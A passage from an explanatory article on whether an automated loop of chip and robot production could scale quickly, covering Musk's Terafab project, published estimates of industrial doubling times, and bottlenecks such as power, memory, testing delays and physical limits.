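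For now, no single fab, company or country has parts closure for advanced chips.

### Terafab

Elon Musk's Terafab is the largest attempt to bring more of the chain together in one place. He announced it on 21 March 2026 as a joint project of Tesla, SpaceX and his AI company xAI. It would make processors and memory, package and test them, and produce the photomasks, all on one site. Musk said this would create an "incredibly fast recursive loop for improving the chip design", according to CBS News' *What is Elon Musk's Terafab chip project?*

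In this loop, engineers would design a chip, make the masks, produce and test the chip, correct the masks and start again. Chipmakers normally use different sites for processors, memory and packaging, as Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* explains, so putting everything on one site should reduce transport and waiting. The project's designers hope to cut a new chip's development cycle from 6–9 months to a few weeks, according to *1 тераватт вычислительных мощностей и 1 млн кремниевых пластин в месяц* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

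Fast turnaround would be difficult for a completely new advanced chip, which normally spends 14 to 20 weeks in the fab. Urgent wafers can skip the queues, but they still have to go through every step. Fast turnaround is more realistic for small corrections, because engineers who change only the upper layers of wiring can use wafers whose lower layers are already finished.

Terafab would speed up the testing part of the chip technology loop, but people would still be in charge of it. The plan doesn't amount to a chip production loop. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026), the first phase will bring 3,000 jobs for engineers, technicians and plant operators. Perfscience's *Bernstein says Elon Musk's Terafab semiconductor project* reports that Tesla's job advertisements ask for at least ten years' experience and readiness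 to support production around the clock. The tools will come from ASML and the other established suppliers. Some of the chips would go into Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots. Such robots might one day help to build fabs, but the announced construction plan doesn't include this.

Musk told an audience that he is building Terafab because his suppliers are unwilling to expand as fast as he wants, according to Manufacturing Dive. He estimates that the industry's chip and memory capacity is growing by about 20% a year, a rate that would double it every 3.8 years, according to 陳 in *「你相信馬斯克嗎？」Terafab超級晶片計畫考驗特斯拉投資人信心*.

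#### The target

Terafab's stated target is one terawatt of chips a year, meaning that the chips it made in one year would together draw a terawatt of electrical power when running. That is about twice the average electricity consumption of the United States. Musk expects his AI companies to have 13 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. Terafab would have to add 77 times as much every year to meet its target.

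In March, analysts at the investment firm Bernstein estimated what this would take with chips like Nvidia's. According to 陳, they calculated that Terafab would need 7 to 18 million wafers a month from about 140 to 360 fabs. At $35 billion each, the fabs would cost between $5 trillion and $13 trillion. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab* criticises some of the assumptions, such as a capacity of 50,000 wafers a month for every fab. A leading processor fab typically processes about 20,000, and a memory fab more than 50,000. It suggests that $5 trillion may be too high but accepts a total of several trillion.

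Terafab's more detailed plans are much smaller than its headline target. In November Nikkei reported that the project had told equipment suppliers to expect about a million wafers a month, 700,000 of them for memory and 300,000 for processors. iXBT gives the date as 2032, while Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* puts it later. Even the memory part would match Samsung's entire present output of DRAM, the main type of computer memory. But a terawatt of Nvidia-type chips takes about 25 million processor wafers a year, according to the Bernstein figures in Tom's Hardware's analysis, and Terafab would make

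300,000 × 12 = 3.6 million

or about a seventh of that. To reach a terawatt, it would need chips that use far less silicon for each watt, or several more Terafabs. Bernstein left room for this, since its analysts called the project too idealistic "especially" if computing architecture stays as it is.

#### Money and construction

SpaceX has announced an investment of more than $16.8 billion for the first phase, and Texas has added a $30 million grant. A May filing put the factory's cost at $55 billion, and possibly as much as $119 billion, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026). By Bernstein's rule of $35 billion for 50,000 wafers a month, $16.8 billion would pay for about 24,000 wafers a month and $119 billion for 170,000. 蔡 reports an initial target of 100,000 wafers a month.

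Construction has begun. SpaceX broke ground in April on a smaller research fab in Austin, and Intel joined the project the same month, offering its newest manufacturing process, 14A. Builders had poured concrete foundations at the main site in Grimes County, north-west of Houston, by late September, according to Jin (2026) in *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab*. Obando (2026) reports in *$17B Tesla manufacturing plant led October’s construction starts rebound* that Dodge Construction Network, which tracks building projects, counted the first phase among October's construction starts. It was the largest non-housing start in the US that month, according to Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026). Photographs in *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab обретает формы* (2026) show new structures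 on the site at the end of November.

*SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* (Graves, 2026) reports that officials were still reviewing some of the permits in early December. These cover construction from 1 December 2026 to the end of 2028. The first phase is only part of the planned factory, which would have 100 million square feet of floor space when finished, more than five times as much as the largest building in the world (Fortune, 2026).

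On 20 October Musk said he hoped to make a test chip in Austin around the second quarter of 2027 and to begin volume production in Grimes County in the third or fourth quarter of 2028. He called the dates highly aspirational, with "big error bars". Tom's Hardware, citing unofficial sources, reports that Terafab's first EUV machine will arrive in mid-2027. The schedule allows about two years from the first foundations to volume production. TSMC took longer at Fab 18 in Taiwan, even though its workforce had done this many times before. Wei's figures would put full production between late 2029 and late 2031. Analysts at Bank of America expect volume production in 2029 at the earliest, according to 蔡.

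#### The doubts

Most analysts and industry figures quoted in the press are sceptical, and cost is only one of their reasons. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that matching TSMC is almost impossible even for someone as clever as Musk. TSMC spent more than thirty years developing its processes and has over 20,000 research engineers. An analyst at Hanwha Securities told the Korea Economic Daily that Intel's help could save Terafab much of that time. But Intel has struggled with its own recent processes and has not yet made 14A chips in large volumes.

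Musk confirmed in October that he was also talking to TSMC. He later denied rumours that TSMC would take over the factory and said his own companies would build and run it, though he left open the possibility of TSMC renting part of it, according to Origo. Such a deal would make success more likely, but it would also make Terafab more like an ordinary TSMC fab in a building owned by Musk's companies.

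Terafab has supporters too. Pierre Ferragu of New Street Research called it a "holy grail" that brings together twelve years of progress in chipmaking. Bernstein's analysts had doubts about the cost but noted that Musk has often done what people considered impossible.

The technology consultant Tim Farrar compared Terafab to the "alien dreadnought", the fully automated car factory that Musk proposed in 2016 and later scaled back. After Tesla's Model 3 production line ran into trouble, Musk admitted in 2018 that the company had automated too much. Car parts are large, easy to see and fairly tolerant of small errors, so making cars is much easier to automate than making chips.

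## How fast could a fully automated loop double its output?

Several estimates put the first doubling of a fully automated industry at roughly a year, using existing kinds of machines. By comparison, an economy that grows by 3% a year takes 23 years to double. The estimates assume that robots can do every physical job and that AI directs them, but they don't include a date for when this will happen. They also cover industry in general, whereas a hardware loop would have to double its chip factories.

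### The industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, gives the most detailed early estimates. An industrial explosion is a rapid rise in physical production driven by automated factories building more automated factories. Forethought expects three stages.

In the first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI tells them how. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so AI could watch each job, give advice on the spot and coordinate whole factories. Forethought estimates the gain by multiplying three factors. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so good advice might double output per worker. The best-run firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI might also double the manual workforce. Together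 these factors give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which Forethought rounds to a one-time gain of about tenfold.

The factor of three looks too high. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, examined the same gap in his essay series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He cites American data showing that a plant at the 90th percentile makes about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. Only about a third of the spread between plants comes from things AI could supply, such as better management. Supplying them would raise output by 12–15%. Using that figure instead of the factor of three reduces the total gain from twelvefold to about 4.5-fold. Twice as many workers would also need more tools and machines to produce twice as much.

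In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and a network of factories copies itself without human help. Forethought expects few of the robots to be humanoid in the long run. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build objects from the atomic scale up. Small things can copy themselves faster, partly because they have more surface area for their mass and so take in materials more quickly. Nobody has built such machines, and the estimates of a one-year doubling don't depend on them.

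### Two routes to one year

Forethought's preferred method compares what factories produce in a year with what the factories themselves are worth. It cites figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis for 2022, when American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (Forethought prints both numbers in billions, but this must be a slip, since private industry in the US has about $27 trillion of buildings and equipment by Binder's count in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The ratio is the same either way.) If all of that output consisted of new factories and machines, matching the existing stock would take

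5.4 / 2.6 = 2.1 years

Forethought notes that the calculation leaves out human labour, which makes up very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, but that automated factories could make up for this by running day and night. It adds that better management by AI might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less.

The estimate is conservative in one respect because it ignores compounding, which would cut the doubling time from 2.1 years to 1.4. But American manufacturers also make a lot of food, medicine and fuel, and their plants can't simply switch to making machine tools. Value added leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories, whose output would also have to double. The adjustment for better management is partly based on the same threefold gap between firms, so it may be much too large.

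The other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a related paper, estimates six months in a similar way.

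Forethought considers a doubling time of five months too short, because the $100,000 for each robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. Factory owners might normally spread that cost over ten years, but if the number of robots doubled every two years, the robots' earnings would have to cover new factories about five times as fast. Even if the factory accounted for the whole $100,000, the cost per robot would rise to $500,000, and each robot would earn $480,000 in two years. Doubling every two years is therefore just about affordable, while doubling faster would cost more because fast construction is expensive. Forethought settles on one to two years, then halves that estimate on the assumption that AI removes the cost of human thinking from building robots.

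A more basic problem with using the wage is that it depends on today's stock of machines. A worker's labour is worth $40,000 a year alongside those machines, but if the number of robots grew much faster than the number of machines for them to operate, an additional robot would soon be worth far less. So even if robots pay for themselves in five months, the industry could take much longer to double.

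Forethought puts less weight on this second method. The main text gives an initial doubling time on the order of a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years", so three years is a reasonable alternative to one.

### Counting the whole supply chain

Binder's calculation includes the mines and power stations. It uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of 398 industries buys from the others. The table for steel shows how much ore, coal and electricity go into a dollar's worth of output. Other data show how much buildings and machinery each industry needs and how fast they wear out. John von Neumann, who also designed the self-copying machine, worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. The calculation finds the mix of industries that can all expand at the same rate when they reinvest everything they make.

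The table gives Binder's results as doubling times, and each row adds one complication. The middle column assumes that plants run around the clock, as in a wartime emergency, with normal stops for maintenance. The last column assumes that they never stop.

| | Emergency running | No stops |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Robots and computers replace workers at a cost | 0.9 years | 0.55 years |
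| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| Equipment and buildings take time to install | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| People consume part of the output | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and pays for itself in six weeks. Even free robots would not let the economy double much faster, because buildings, machinery and metals are the main limits on its growth.

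The agreement between Binder and Forethought is weaker evidence than it looks. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting its first method, Davidson commented on Binder's work, and both calculations depend on American data about physical capital. But Binder also repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries. The average doubling time was 1.3 years, excluding two countries with unreliable data.

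All these figures describe an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth. In that mix, construction would make up about 20% of output instead of 5%, and machinery 17% instead of 1%. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that the first doubling of today's whole economy would take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

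Binder also considers what would happen if robots made it worthwhile to change production methods, for example by leaving out offices and using cheaper machines that wear out sooner. He estimates a doubling time of four to eight months with existing or older technology. The estimates of how far each kind of equipment could be simplified are rough, because they came from an AI system and weren't based on measurements.

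### Is chipmaking like average manufacturing?

Industries vary widely around the manufacturing average. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how long an industry must run before the electricity used to make its materials and other supplies equals the electricity that went into building its plant. The estimates are 38 days for aluminium, 72 for copper and similar metals, and 235 for semiconductors, about six times as long as for aluminium.

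Delays also cost more in a fast-growing industry. Suppose that a group of fabs and toolmakers could produce its own worth of new plant every year. With no delay it would double in about eight months. If each new fab took two years to build, materials would sit idle for about a year on average, since builders install some at the start and some at the end. The growth rate g would then satisfy

g = e^(−g)

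which gives g = 0.57 and a doubling time of about 15 months. If the plant became twice as productive, the doubling time would fall only to about 10 months. The wafers' three months in the fab would add a further delay.

In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader suspected that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck to doubling physical capital every year, if not from the first doubling then perhaps after the fourth. Binder replied that chipmaking needs only a small fraction of the economy's capital, so the economy could make up for long delays by building more plant in advance. He acknowledged that he had not investigated chips in detail and that a larger sector in his tables might contain a hidden bottleneck. Another reader suggested that older chips, which don't need EUV lithography, would be much easier to multiply.

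Binder's reply holds for an economy that needs few chips. In his model, data centres account for only 0.5% of output, because he assumes that one server with eight AI chips can do the thinking of more than a hundred workers. A hardware loop built to multiply compute would put a far larger share of its output into chips, so its growth would depend more on how fast fabs and their suppliers could expand. Manufacturing averages are a fair guide to how fast robots and buildings could multiply, but a one-year doubling is probably too optimistic for advanced chips made with today's technology.

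### Experience curves

After the first doubling, practice and research should make each robot cheaper to build. An experience curve describes this as a fixed percentage fall in unit cost each time cumulative production doubles. If that cost halves, the same resources can build twice as many robots, and the growth rate doubles.

Forethought found no trustworthy data for robots, so it collected figures from other industries. Hardware costs halved after 1 to 2.5 doublings of production, chemical costs after 1 to 10, and energy technology costs after 2 to 10. The figure is 3 for the American economy and 0.2 for Moore's Law. The last two figures are for doublings of research spending instead of production, so applying them to robots assumes that robot research grows in step with the number of robots. Forethought concludes that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before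 its growth rate doubled.

Suppose that the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles every three doublings. Each doubling then takes 2^(−1/3), or 0.79 times, as long as the one before. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, which take

1 + 0.79 + 0.63 + 0.50 + … + 0.125 = 4.4 years

The tenth doubling takes only six and a half weeks. The next table gives the time for ten doublings under other assumptions.

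| How often the growth rate doubles | First doubling takes 1 year | First doubling takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| After every doubling of output | 2.0 years | 6.0 years |
| Every three doublings | 4.4 years | 13.1 years |
| Every five doublings | 5.8 years | 17.4 years |
| Never | 10 years | 30 years |

Starting from a doubling time of three years instead of one makes everything take three times as long. Even if the doubling time never improved, a thousandfold increase would take one to three decades, far faster than any industrial economy has grown.

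The curves come from industries in which people designed the products, ran the factories and had years to learn between doublings. In a loop that doubled every few weeks, engineers or AI systems would have little time to test one generation of machines before building the next. Forethought warns that any necessary type of factory or machine could limit the whole expansion if it has a less favourable curve and no substitute. EUV machines would be an obvious candidate.

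Forethought also extends the curves to the largest number of robots the Earth might support. If robots used 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet and each needed 100 watts, about as much as a human body, there could be 100 trillion of them. That is a billion times the number of humanoids ever built by 2025, or about thirty doublings. If the growth rate doubled with every three doublings of the robot population, the doubling time would fall from a year to about nine hours. On Forethought's most favourable curve, it would fall to less than a second. No factory could copy itself in a second, so the curves would have to flatten long before then.

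### Flies, rats and duckweed

Forethought bases a more believable limit on living things. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build complicated machines, so Forethought prefers to use animals with brains. A fruit fly becomes an adult in seven days and can then lay up to 100 eggs a day. A pair could therefore become about a hundred adults in eight days, which means doubling about every day and a half. Rats can double in about six weeks. Forethought concludes that the fastest robot doublings might take days or weeks.

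Flies and rats depend on a plentiful supply of complex molecules that other organisms have already built. *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (Jun, Si and colleagues, 2017) describes the same advantage in the bacterium *E. coli*, which can make all its own amino acids but grows faster when it is given them. The bacteria stop growing when they run out of nutrients. A factory that starts from ore has to do much more of the building itself.

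Duckweed, a floating plant, is a better comparison than flies because it grows from light, water, air and simple minerals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that it can double its mass in less than 48 hours. But duckweed can't make a chip, and Binder adds that even the fastest algae can't generate electricity, hold up large structures or move energy over long distances. Robots in a loop would also need to follow instructions from an AI system, which flies can't do, as Forethought acknowledges.

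Biology shows that matter can copy itself within days, but it doesn't show that a system able to make chips can copy itself that fast. It also doesn't set a strict lower limit on doubling time, because evolution never selected organisms for building factories as fast as possible.

### Energy payback

Solar-powered factories face a limit that is easier to calculate. A solar panel's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce the energy that went into making it. Suppose that a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, so its payback time is ten days. Even if it devoted all its output to making more panels, and everything else were free, the number of panels could not double in less than

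10 × ln 2 = 6.9 days

Present solar power is much slower. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates a payback time of about 1.6 years when the whole power sector uses large solar farms, which rules out doubling in less than 1.1 years. The entire economy could then double every 17 months at best, compared with every 7 months if it kept burning fossil fuels.

Most of the material in a modern solar panel makes it last for decades. In an economy that doubled every few months, a panel would need to last only about a year. Binder therefore designed a thin plastic film that robots could unroll and staple to the ground, with cheap iron-air batteries for the night. With 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would generate as much energy as it took to make in about ten days. After including the energy needed to build the factories and the time each step takes, he puts the shortest possible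 doubling time at 16 days. His other versions range from about 9 to 23 days.

Binder developed this design with help from AI, and it exists only on paper. It depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale and a battery catalyst that engineers have tested for only hundreds of hours. It suggests that energy payback need not prevent doublings within weeks if technology improves a great deal. Binder thinks robots and chips might be a tighter constraint, because they have longer supply chains and are harder to analyse from basic physics.

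### Other ways to estimate the speed

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. This growth started from almost nothing, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Output of industrial robot arms was about 570,000 and took eight years to double.

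Denain and Rivière then looked at emergencies that suddenly raised demand. American fighter plane production grew by 25% a year before the Second World War, and then 2.8-fold a year. A similar acceleration would let output of established robot types double every 10 to 16 months. If very capable robots created enormous demand at the end of 2027, they think producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. The main limit would be the supply of precision gears for robot joints.

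Their forecast mostly leaves out robots that build robots, so it can't confirm Forethought's figure for a closed loop. But it shows that factories run by people might double robot production in about a year if demand were high enough. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) also models production organised by people separately from production by robots, and only the part about production organised by people is based on data.

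Economists' models give a wider range of answers. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu asked whether AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year, about ten times the current rate. Output would then double every 2.6 years. After weighing nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, they concluded that such growth was plausible but that high confidence in it was unwarranted. Jones and Tonetti, who fitted a model to seventy years of American data, expect a slower change because the tasks that are hardest to automate hold back total output.

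*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, objects that models like Erdil and Besiroglu's depend on the assumption that doubling the machines exactly doubles output. If output rises even slightly less, growth eventually slows down. This is correct, but growth can take a long time to slow much. Suppose that doubling the machines raises output by a factor of 2^0.9, or 1.87, and that the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings of the machines then take about 14 years instead of 10. If output rises by a factor of only 2^0.5, or 1.41, they take 75 years. A small shortfall therefore matters little for the first thousandfold increase in machines, but a large one would prevent an explosion.

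In a 2000 paper, Robin Hanson, one of Yudkowsky's early critics, used past economic growth rather than robots to estimate how fast output could double. He fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three periods of steady growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. Each grew roughly a hundred times as fast as the one before. He wrote that this "weakly suggests" a new period with a doubling time measured in days. Two past transitions are very little evidence for a third, and the pattern doesn't show that chip factories in particular could expand that fast. Binder also cites a 2001 model of Hanson's, which starts from machines replacing workers, as consistent with a doubling time of about a year.

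Some forecasts that sound much slower imply doubling times close to these figures. In the Asterisk conversation *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one speaker expected it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Starting from 100,000 robots, that is 10 to 13 doublings, or one every nine months to two years. The forecast was for robots that companies build and sell in the ordinary way, and it included time for new factories and regulatory approval.

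## What could slow the loop or stop it?

A doubling every year is possible only if all the loop's inputs, from test wafers to electricity to money, can grow together. If one input grows more slowly than the rest and nothing can replace it, the whole loop slows down. Sceptics and proponents mostly agree on which inputs might run short, but they disagree about how long each shortage would last once capable AI started working on it.

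### The slowest necessary input

Suppose that developing a new way of making chips takes 100 days. Engineers spend 90 days thinking and 10 days running tests, and they can't do both at once. If AI makes the thinking instant, the project still takes 10 days, so it runs only ten times as fast. Any further improvement in thinking makes no difference. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes instant, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

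1 / (1 − p)

which is 10 when p is 0.9 and 100 when p is 0.99.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) apply similar reasoning to whole economies. They model output as the result of many necessary tasks that are poor substitutes for each other, so growth depends on the tasks that are hardest to improve. They point out that the fastest computer of 2016 did about 180 billion times as many operations per second as Colossus, a British code-breaking machine of 1943. Power stations have become only modestly more efficient, and Carnot's theorem limits how much of their heat any design can turn into work. Economic growth did not accelerate despite the gains in computing.

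How much a shortage matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, it can't do so at all. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what happens if some tasks become infinitely productive and the others stay the same. If the improved tasks made up a share s of all costs, output rises by a factor of

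(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Share of costs that becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main estimate of σ. They estimate that work people could do remotely on a computer makes up about a third of the American economy, so making all of that work infinitely productive would raise output by only about a fifth.

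The formula is pessimistic because it assumes the remaining tasks gain no workers or machines. If 90% of an economy's workers and machines were freed for other work and could all do the remaining 10% equally well, those tasks would have ten times the resources, and output would rise at least tenfold even with σ at zero. A chip designer can't easily switch to polishing mirrors for EUV machines, but general-purpose robots might be able to.

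Jones and Tonetti also simulate the American economy as machines take over more tasks in both production and research. If machines keep improving at their historical rate, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, and no essential task always needs a person, income becomes infinite around 2060. If 3% of tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls back towards the rate at which people themselves become more productive, which the model sets at 0.5% a year. These numbers are preliminary. A closed hardware loop by definition has no human tasks left, so this result is mainly a reason to think that closure could take a long time. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones calls an acceleration of growth "distinctly possible", though weak links would probably slow it.

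The usual reply is that people would automate the remaining tasks too. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model spreads each new idea across all tasks, whereas companies would have strong reasons to concentrate their research on whatever was holding them up. Coey adds that AI systems that work like additional employees would relieve the labour shortage that slows growth in the model, but admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them. Davidson and colleagues built a model with bottlenecks and found that growth can still explode if tasks are automated fast enough.

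The 100-day project shows how fast that would have to be. If AI halved the 10 days of testing every year, to 5 days, then 2.5 and so on, the project's speed would double every year, which is ordinary exponential growth. For the growth rate itself to rise, AI would have to remove a larger share of the remaining time each year than the year before. Aghion and colleagues get a similar result for research. If machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks every year, growth is faster than it would otherwise be, but it doesn't explode.

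### Computing power and human judgement

AI research needs chips as well as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that there could be too little compute to test new algorithms, run the AI researchers, or train new systems. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists this among the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

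Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test whether researchers and compute can replace each other. They can in one model, but not in a second that accounts for how large the leading experiments have become. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, treats this disagreement as the main open question about whether the software loop could keep accelerating. Data from four companies may not be enough to answer it. A shortage of compute is much less of a problem for the hardware loop, because that loop produces chips.

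Human judgement could also become the scarce input. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) uses a simplified model in which every project consists of many small decisions, and a fixed share of them are too unfamiliar for the AI to make. People must make those decisions and check the results. Unless that share is zero, the human effort needed grows in proportion to the size of the project. If people had to make one decision in a thousand, a loop that did a thousand times as much design work would need a thousand times as many human decisions. The share could keep falling as the AI is trained on decisions that were once unfamiliar, but people would keep up only if the share fell faster than the loop grew.

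### Tests that take time

Engineers have to try a new chipmaking process on real wafers, because no simulation captures everything that happens to the materials. Each round of trials usually takes at least 14 weeks in the fab. If perfecting a process took ten rounds, each based on the results of the last, the work would take at least 140 weeks, or about 2.7 years. More researchers could shorten it only by choosing better trials.

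Some tests can begin only when a chip is finished. Chipmakers commonly check whether a design will last for years by running samples at high temperature for 1,000 hours, about six weeks. The heat speeds up many kinds of wear, but a new material could fail in a way that heat doesn't speed up.

Engineers can already save time by giving wafers in the same batch different treatments, so that one round tests many recipes, and by putting wafers through only the few steps they want to study. AI could save more time with better simulations that rule out most bad ideas in advance. Suppose that simulation cut the ten rounds to three, and that a special pilot line did 1,000 steps at an average of half an hour each, with no waiting in between. A round would then take 500 hours, or about three weeks, and the whole project would take nine weeks instead of 140. That improvement would be hard to repeat,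 because cutting the nine weeks by the same factor again would require the line to do each step in about two minutes.

Trammell adds that AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people. A new copy of an AI researcher can start with everything the others know, and all the copies can share their code and records. He expects this to bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together. But copies of the same system tend to make the same mistakes, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than an Einstein and a Bohr. To measure how many copies can usefully work together, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and seeing when additional agents start to repeat each other's work.

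Slow tests matter more for making better chips than for making more of them. Robots that copy a working fab don't need a new process, although they still have to tune the new equipment. More fabs can also supply more test wafers, so the number of trials could grow with the loop even if each trial took as long as before.

### Electricity and memory

AI companies already face shortages that they can't solve quickly with money. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that a shortage of powered buildings to put chips in had replaced the shortage of chips as his biggest problem. The same month Bloomberg reported that two new data centres in Santa Clara, California, stood empty because the local utility could not yet supply them with enough electricity.

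Prices on the largest American power grid give a better measure of the shortage. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, pays power stations in advance to be available when it needs them. For 2024–25 it paid $29 per megawatt per day. In the December 2025 auction for 2027–28, the price reached the maximum allowed, $333. Even at that price, PJM fell about 6.6 gigawatts short of the capacity it wanted. Data centres were responsible for most of the growth in expected demand.

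The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's total, and would use about 945 by 2030, which is growth of about 15% a year. If the electricity for AI chips grew no faster than that, a loop could double its compute every year only if chips did about 1.7 times as much work per joule as the year before.

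Some companies can get around a slow grid by generating their own power. In 2024 xAI installed 100,000 AI chips at its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days, and ran mobile gas turbines on site because the grid could not supply enough power in time. But manufacturers of large gas turbines now have years of orders to fill, so not every company can do the same.

Memory is scarce for a different reason. AI chips keep their data in high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of DRAM chips mounted beside the processor. Micron says this memory takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. Memory makers had cut their investment after heavy losses in 2022 and 2023, so when they moved production to high-bandwidth memory, ordinary memory ran short too. In January 2026 the market research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise by 55–60%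 in one quarter. A month later it raised the forecast to 90–95%.

Faster processors don't help much if they spend their time waiting for data, so the memory shortage is a real example of a weak link. The shortage probably explains why Terafab's plans set aside 700,000 of a million wafers a month for memory. High prices have already led the memory makers to build new fabs, though these will take years to start production. Shortages of this kind could slow the first rounds of a loop considerably. They are weaker evidence about later rounds, because they reflect how fast people can build power stations and fabs.

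### What physics allows

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and physics sets a minimum for part of it. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Before erasure the bit could be a zero or a one, and afterwards it can only be a zero. The disorder that the bit loses has to go somewhere, and it goes into the surroundings as heat. At 300 kelvins, the temperature of a warm room,

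E = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

Cooling a chip to 3 kelvins would make the minimum energy a hundred times smaller. But even a perfect refrigerator would use all the saved energy pumping the chip's heat into a warm room.

Current chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, uses 700 watts to do just under 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That is roughly 250 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. But a single operation erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, which is only a guess, chips could become about 250,000 times as efficient before reaching the limit.

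Forethought reaches a similar figure. It estimates that chip technology could improve by about six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) if chips came close to Landauer's limit, but by only about two with the present kind of chip. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might allow even greater improvement. Chip production could grow by about five orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth, and by another nine if solar collectors in space captured all the Sun's energy.

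We can roughly check the production estimate against the amount of sunlight. Data centres used an average of 47 gigawatts in 2024. A hundred thousand times as much would be 4,700 terawatts, or nearly 3% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Solar panels supplying this much power would cover a large part of the planet's land. Nuclear reactors supplying it would add about 9 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, more than twice the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. People might well stop the expansion long before then.

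Forethought calls these numbers very rough. Four of the six orders of magnitude for chip technology depend on kinds of chip that nobody has built. Landauer's formula also applies only to erasing bits, but real chips lose much of their energy in the wires and need strong signals to avoid errors.

Large errors would not change the conclusion much, however. Six orders of magnitude from better chips and five from more chips make eleven in total, or about 37 doublings. At one doubling a year, the loop could run for 37 years. If chips improved by only two orders of magnitude, the loop could still go through 23 doublings. Limits this far away would eventually end the loop, but they would not prevent it from starting. Forethought adds that more distant limits give a loop more time to accelerate, so it reaches a higher top speed.

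These are increases in compute, and AI might improve much less. Forethought estimates that GPT-4 had about three orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3. If that relationship continued, six orders of magnitude from better chips would bring only about two more improvements the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

### Money, permits and trade

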